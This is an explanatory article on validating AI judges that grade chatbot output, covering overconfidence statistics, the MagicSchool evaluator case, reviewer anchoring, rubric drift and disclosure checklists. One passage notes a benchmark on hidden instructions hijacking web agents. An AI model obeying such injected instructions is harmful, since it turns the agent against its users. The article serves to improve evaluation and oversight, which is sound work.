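A judge can report as much confidence in a wrong verdict as in a right one. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 14 judges for a verdict and a confidence level on each pair of answers in JudgeBench. GPT-4o was right 49.7% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 39 points. DeepSeek-R1 was right 76.9% of the time, with a gap of 12 points. The scoring may exaggerate these gaps, because Mistral Nemo scored only 20.3%, well below the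 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that a judge had to choose correctly in both orders, as in the original JudgeBench tests.

Newer judges are more accurate, but they still make many of their errors with high confidence. Li and colleagues report what share of each judge's errors came with a confidence of at least 0.9:

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
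| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

If a team accepted every verdict at 0.9 or above, its experts would miss about two thirds of Gemini's errors on JudgeBench, except for any included in the random audit.

On some tasks, no confidence threshold helps. Li and colleagues had JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 look for invented claims in 200 chatbot replies without any reference material. The judges agreed with the human labels on only 54% to 56% of the replies, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's confidence was no better than chance at separating its correct verdicts from its errors.

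Other ways of measuring a judge's confidence can work better than asking it for a number. Jung and colleagues queried the judge five times, each time showing it examples of a different person's past choices, and used the agreement among its answers as the measure of confidence. This cut GPT-4-Turbo's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 21.5 points to 9.5 on one set of chatbot answers. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), a separately trained confidence estimator met an 85% agreement target more often than Jung and colleagues' method on four datasets.

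### The MagicSchool deployment

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, faced too many false alarms. The company uses 21 AI evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as harmful advice, false facts, excessive praise or a reply that breaks off. They check answers afterward, while a separate system moderates students' chats in real time. Over six months, the evaluators ran 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures. A second model did not confirm 94% of those failures.

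The team made three changes:

- Sixteen of the evaluators now run the same judge up to three, four or five times, and flag an answer only if every run fails it. The first run that passes the answer ends the process, which keeps costs down.
- Each evaluator uses the judge model that suited it best, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5.
- Most of the rubrics are softer. Depending on the evaluator, the judge should fail only clear violations, fail only those that dominate the reply, or consider the reply as a whole instead of failing it for one item on a checklist. The old rubric on flattery failed any reply with three phrases of praise close together, even if it also corrected the student's mistakes.

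The team compared the old and new evaluators on 2,482 synthetic test cases:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were correct | 24 | 43 |
| Precision per flag | 0.6% | 48.9% |

About half of the flags an analyst reads are now real failures, up from one in 167. But the team tuned the evaluators on these same cases, so precision on new cases may be lower. The rise from 24 correct flags to 43 may also be partly due to a difference between the audits, since fixed rules helped to sort the 4,002 old flags, while people checked all 88 new ones.

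To check for missed failures, the team used 570 other synthetic cases, 12 to 79 per evaluator, each with an obvious violation that people had confirmed. Every evaluator caught all of its cases. Before the changes, the worst had caught only 73%. This is good evidence that the evaluators still catch blatant failures, but it doesn't show how many subtler ones they miss. The softer rubrics may well have increased that number, since many of them include an instruction to pass doubtful cases.

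If an answer fails only when every run fails it, the judge will also miss more bad answers. Suppose three runs are independent, and each fails 10% of good answers and 80% of bad ones. All three will fail a good answer only 0.1% of the time, but they will fail a bad one only 51% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept the extra misses because their analysts' time is scarce, and say that the rule would be wrong for real-time moderation. They keep a separate list of answers on which the runs disagreed.

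A random audit would help less with failures this rare. If one in 1,000 passed answers contains a failure, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. Auditing extra answers with split verdicts would probably find more failures, but the random sample is still needed to catch those that the judge passes without a split verdict.

### Reviewers who see the judge's verdict first

Human review can fail if reviewers see the judge's verdict before forming their own view. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes a study in which 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations, some with a model's suggestions and some without. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People followed them so often that the overall mix of labels changed, and models appeared to do better when the researchers scored them against these labels. The tasks were subjective,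 so the effect may be smaller where a reviewer can look up the answer.

Suppose an expert working alone would agree with the judge on 80 of 100 answers. If seeing the judge's verdicts leads the expert to adopt them on half of the other 20, measured agreement rises to 90%, although the judge is no better.

The simplest remedy is blind labelling. For *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents whose tools fail without warning, three people labelled 100 runs before seeing the automatic labels, then said whether they agreed with them. The researchers treat the blind labels as the main evidence, because the judge's explanations could have influenced the later answers.

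Reviewers also need a way to settle disagreements, a step called adjudication. For *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers checked a random 400 of the 6,913 items that an automated process had accepted. They worked independently, without seeing the models' judgments, then resolved their disagreements by rereading the text and recorded their reasons. This can be better than a majority vote, which would overrule a reviewer who was the only one to notice an error.

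If reviewers have to see the verdicts, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests planting some wrong ones and counting how many the reviewers catch.

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* says that blind grading leaves experts without help on long answers and complex rubrics. The paper proposes that experts list the facts a good answer should contain, and that an AI judge then look for those facts in each answer. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) takes the same approach, which uses the experts' knowledge without showing them a verdict. But the judge won't check for a fact that nobody listed, and people still need to test how well it finds the listed ones.

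### Graders who change their criteria

People often revise their standards as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, two participants wanted a model to extract only proper nouns, and at first failed any output that contained something else. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of them also gave some outputs a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that evaluators added criteria after reading outputs, often about formatting and readability.

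These changes can improve the rubric, because it is hard to predict how a model will fail. But grades from before and after a change measure different things, and a calibration set that mixes them is a poor test of a judge. A team can reduce the problem by grading a small pilot batch, revising the rubric, and then keeping that version unchanged while experts label the calibration set. One participant suggested looking at at least 20 examples before choosing criteria. If the rubric has to change again later, the experts should regrade the earlier answers.

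### When to repeat the checks

Changing the judge can shift scores in a way that looks like a change in answer quality. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to the judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to investigate before it could rule out a real decline. Running the old and new judges on a fixed set of labelled answers would quickly show how their grading differs. A new version of the chatbot needs fresh labels on its own answers, because a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, as Fiedler's biology test showed.

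A new task needs new labels too, even if the judge and the chatbot stay the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested 13 judges, most of them small, on eight tasks such as maths, coding and summarising. Correcting a judge's confidence with labels from a different task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a simpler correction based on 16 labels from the new task. Sixteen labels can reduce general overconfidence, but they are too few to set a threshold, because even if the judge agreed with all 16, the upper limit on disagreement would be 13%.

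### How safety evaluators check their graders

Safety evaluators also compare their judges with human labels, though the samples vary greatly in size. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, had six people label 90 cases, with two people on each. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), about as closely as they agreed with each other. With only 90 cases, the margin of error on that agreement rate is about 7 points.

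*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests whether hidden instructions can hijack web agents. People labelled 1,584 attacked runs, a random half of the main evaluation, including runs the AI judge had not marked for human review. They agreed with the judge on 88% to 91% of the runs, depending on the label. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement.

Judges may also refuse to grade harmful material. In *UDHRBench*, the safety filter of the Fanar model blocked a disproportionate number of the answers that violated human rights. Leaving those answers out would remove many of the violations the test is meant to find, so people should grade them. MagicSchool's team had a similar problem when commercial models refused to write realistic test cases about self-harm and abuse.

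The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a statistical method for finding out why graders disagree. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, model each score roughly as

score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + effect of this grader on this model

Suppose a person gives model A 7 points and model B 6, while a judge built on model A gives them 7 and 4. The judge's scores average 5.5 and the person's average 6.5, so the judge is one point harsher overall. The judge also puts A three points ahead instead of one, which may mean it favours its own model. The full method treats scores as ordered levels and gives a range of plausible values for each effect. Researchers can add other terms, for example to test whether a grader prefers long answers.

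In one example, agreement between graders was worse than chance, but it rose substantially once the researchers corrected for each grader's general harshness. A safety team that finds this pattern might only need to adjust the judge's scores, whereas random disagreement would be a reason to replace the judge. All the examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how accurate real safety graders are. The method also can't detect violations that the judge and the human graders both overlook.

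### What a report should disclose

*LLJ Cards* (September 2026), by Chehbouni and colleagues, offers a broader checklist for reporting a judged evaluation. It has 45 questions on five cards:

| Card | Examples of what to disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Context | What the evaluation is for, who will use it and who carried it out |
| Evaluation criteria | How the team defined and validated the criteria, and what they leave out |
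| Prototyping | Which judges and prompts the team tried, whether the criteria changed, and when it stopped tuning |
| Pipeline | The judge's version and date of use, the full prompts, and how the final score is computed |
| Evaluation | Evidence that the scores are valid, the harm that wrong scores could do, and plans to recheck or retire the judge |

The prototyping card is especially useful because a team that tries 30 prompts and reports only the best will probably overstate the judge's accuracy. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend developing the judge on a random sample of cases plus some deliberately hard ones. They based the cards on earlier research and didn't test whether they improve evaluations.

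The MagicSchool paper covers many of these points. It names the judge models, describes how the rubrics changed, and discloses that the team tuned and tested the evaluators on the same cases. But the company treats the full rubrics as a trade secret, so outside researchers can't repeat the evaluation.
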